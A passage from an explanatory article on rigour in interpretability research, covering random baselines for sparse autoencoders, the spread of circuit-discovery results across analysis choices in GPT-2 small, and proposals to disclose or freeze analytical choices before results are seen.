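The model can also stay as it is while the researcher randomises parts of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The entries' directions are random and never change, but the SAE learns when to activate each entry.
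- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate an entry are random, and the SAE learns only a threshold and the directions.

The baselines reportedly match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for automated naming, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one feature and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. These figures use the best baseline for each measure. The full results for one architecture, BatchTopK, are less even.

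| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on every measure. Across two models, three layers and two architectures, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for editing, with only three seeds each. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines match the trained SAE, but the gaps are small enough to affect how a score is interpreted. For example, a probing score of 0.72 is 0.22 above the chance level of 0.5 but only 0.03 above the 0.69 that random directions reach.

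The baselines are also less random than they sound. Each entry in a soft-frozen dictionary can still learn a good deal, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the dictionary has practically no chance of containing a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to any given feature. If *r* is an entry's random starting direction and *f* is a real feature at right angles to it, the direction 0.8*r* + 0.6*f* has a similarity of 0.8 with *r*, which the limit allows, and 0.6 with *f*. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of 0.31 with *f*, lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so the room to learn doesn't fully explain the baselines' scores.

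The frozen decoder has a different weakness. It can learn which texts should activate an entry, and probing uses only those activations. The frozen encoder is the strictest test of a claim about what a feature responds to, and only about 30 percent of its features had naming scores above 0.7.

How the random directions are drawn also matters. Drawing them to follow the spread of the real activations, instead of uniformly, raised the variance explained by the frozen decoder from 0.43 to 0.57. Uniform directions may also be too easy to beat when used as random baselines for CCS and PCA.

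Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new SAE, using several seeds, and examining the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each measure. A large gap would show that learning improved the score, but not that the dictionary contains the units the model uses. In a test on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, three of four SAE architectures explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

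### Every defensible combination

The earlier checks all start from the procedure the researcher settled on. Another analyst might reasonably have chosen a different layer, prompt or threshold, and finding out what they would have reported requires running those combinations too.

Mahale varied seven choices in the analysis of circuits, which are subsets of a model's internal connections that supposedly produce some behaviour. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The choices were the objective for finding a circuit, the way of switching off connections, the altered text used for comparison, the measure of success, the size threshold, the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement about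 which layers mattered most and how many components were involved.

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement, reached by 41.1 percent of the combinations, placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next, reached by 28.5 percent, placed it in late layers. Fixing the measure of success, the most influential single choice, lowered the disagreement to 59.4 percent. Much of the remaining disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1 percent of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of equal size disagreed in 38.2 percent of pairs, so the discovered circuits did contain information.

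Mahale considers the strongest objection to be that different circuits may compute the same function, in which case the disagreement would show only that the model has several equivalent descriptions. To test this, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60.3 percent of examples, but their accuracies alone would produce agreement on about 59.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.015, so the circuits were not interchangeable.

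This answers the objection only in part. About a third of the circuits had just ten connections, and circuits of that size were right about half of the time. An analyst would probably have rejected them, and two circuits that are close to guessing will naturally disagree. The largest circuits were right about 95 percent of the time and agreed on 92 percent of examples. Their kappa was also low, which means they made different mistakes, but for most purposes they did the same thing. The study also covers only one model and one task, so the 73.2 percent is not an estimate for interpretability in general.

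The same design works for activation methods. In the invented CCS study, eight middle layers, three prompts, two token positions and two ways of normalising would give 96 combinations. If the median accuracy were 70 percent and only four combinations reached 82 percent, readers would know that the headline accuracy was a favourable case. The researcher should also report which property each direction follows, because two combinations can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes.

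The spread depends on which options someone considers defensible, since adding poor ones widens it and leaving out awkward ones narrows it. Taking every option from published work, as Mahale did, limits this freedom. The check also misses anything that all the combinations share. If they all use the same balanced dataset, or if political leaning is the most salient property at every layer, the results can agree closely and still be wrong about the concept.

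### Disclosure and frozen choices

Lao proposes a short disclosure for computer vision papers that describe a method as unsupervised. Authors would state which pre-trained models they rely on, whether they adapted them, what data those models learned from, how people filtered the data, which variations the method treats as irrelevant, and whether anyone tuned settings on the evaluation data. Lao compares the disclosure to the statements on computing resources that papers already include, and stresses that it should not count against methods that use prior knowledge. A disclosure for activation methods needs to cover less about pre-training and more about the choices made after it.

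| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Whether its training included labelled answers to these or similar tasks |
| Examples | Their source, any filtering or balancing, and the datasets dropped |
| Pairs and prompts | What varies within a pair, who or what sorted the examples, and every prompt tried |
| Fit | What it favours, such as opposite scores, high variance or short sums |
| Layer, seed and feature | The number of options and the rule for choosing among them |
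| Sign and name | Which labels or judge decided them, and which rival names someone tested |
| Controls | Results for random directions and shuffled labels under the same choices, and the spread over combinations |

An author can report much of this in a sentence or two. For the invented study, they could write: "We chose one of 32 layers, and the sign, by accuracy on the 400 test questions, which we balanced using their answers. CCS scored 82 percent and random directions scored 71 percent under the same choices, and CCS scored 74 percent when neither choice used answers."

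Lao discusses an objection that a method's performance matters more than what it is called. This is largely true for a user with labelled test data from the right domain. But someone who wants to use the method where no test is possible needs to know which steps they could still carry out.

Disclosure leaves the procedure as it was, whereas freezing a choice before seeing the answers can support a stronger claim.

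| When the researcher fixed the choices | What a good result can support |
|---|---|
| After seeing the test answers | A direction can separate the classes on these questions, but its score may be inflated |
| With other labelled questions from the same task | The property is decodable, and the test score is a fair estimate |
| With labels from a different task only | The procedure can work on a new task without using its answers |
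| Before seeing any answers, or by a rule that needs none | The method can find the property without labels, given how someone prepared the examples |

Huang and colleagues give an example of a frozen choice. They found that rare SAE features often switch off when someone rewords a text, so they designed a new training objective to prevent this. They chose the objective and its settings on one collection of texts, then tested it on a second. The share of rare features that stayed active rose by 8.83 percentage points on the second collection. The choice cannot have inflated that figure, because they made it without using the second collection.

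The last row of the table is hard to achieve with public benchmarks. Researchers have usually read about which layers and prompts worked on these benchmarks, so their choices can depend on the answers even if nobody on the project has looked at them. Using new questions helps, and so does publishing the analysis plan before running the analysis. Mahale published a time-stamped plan before the main experiment and wrote two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.
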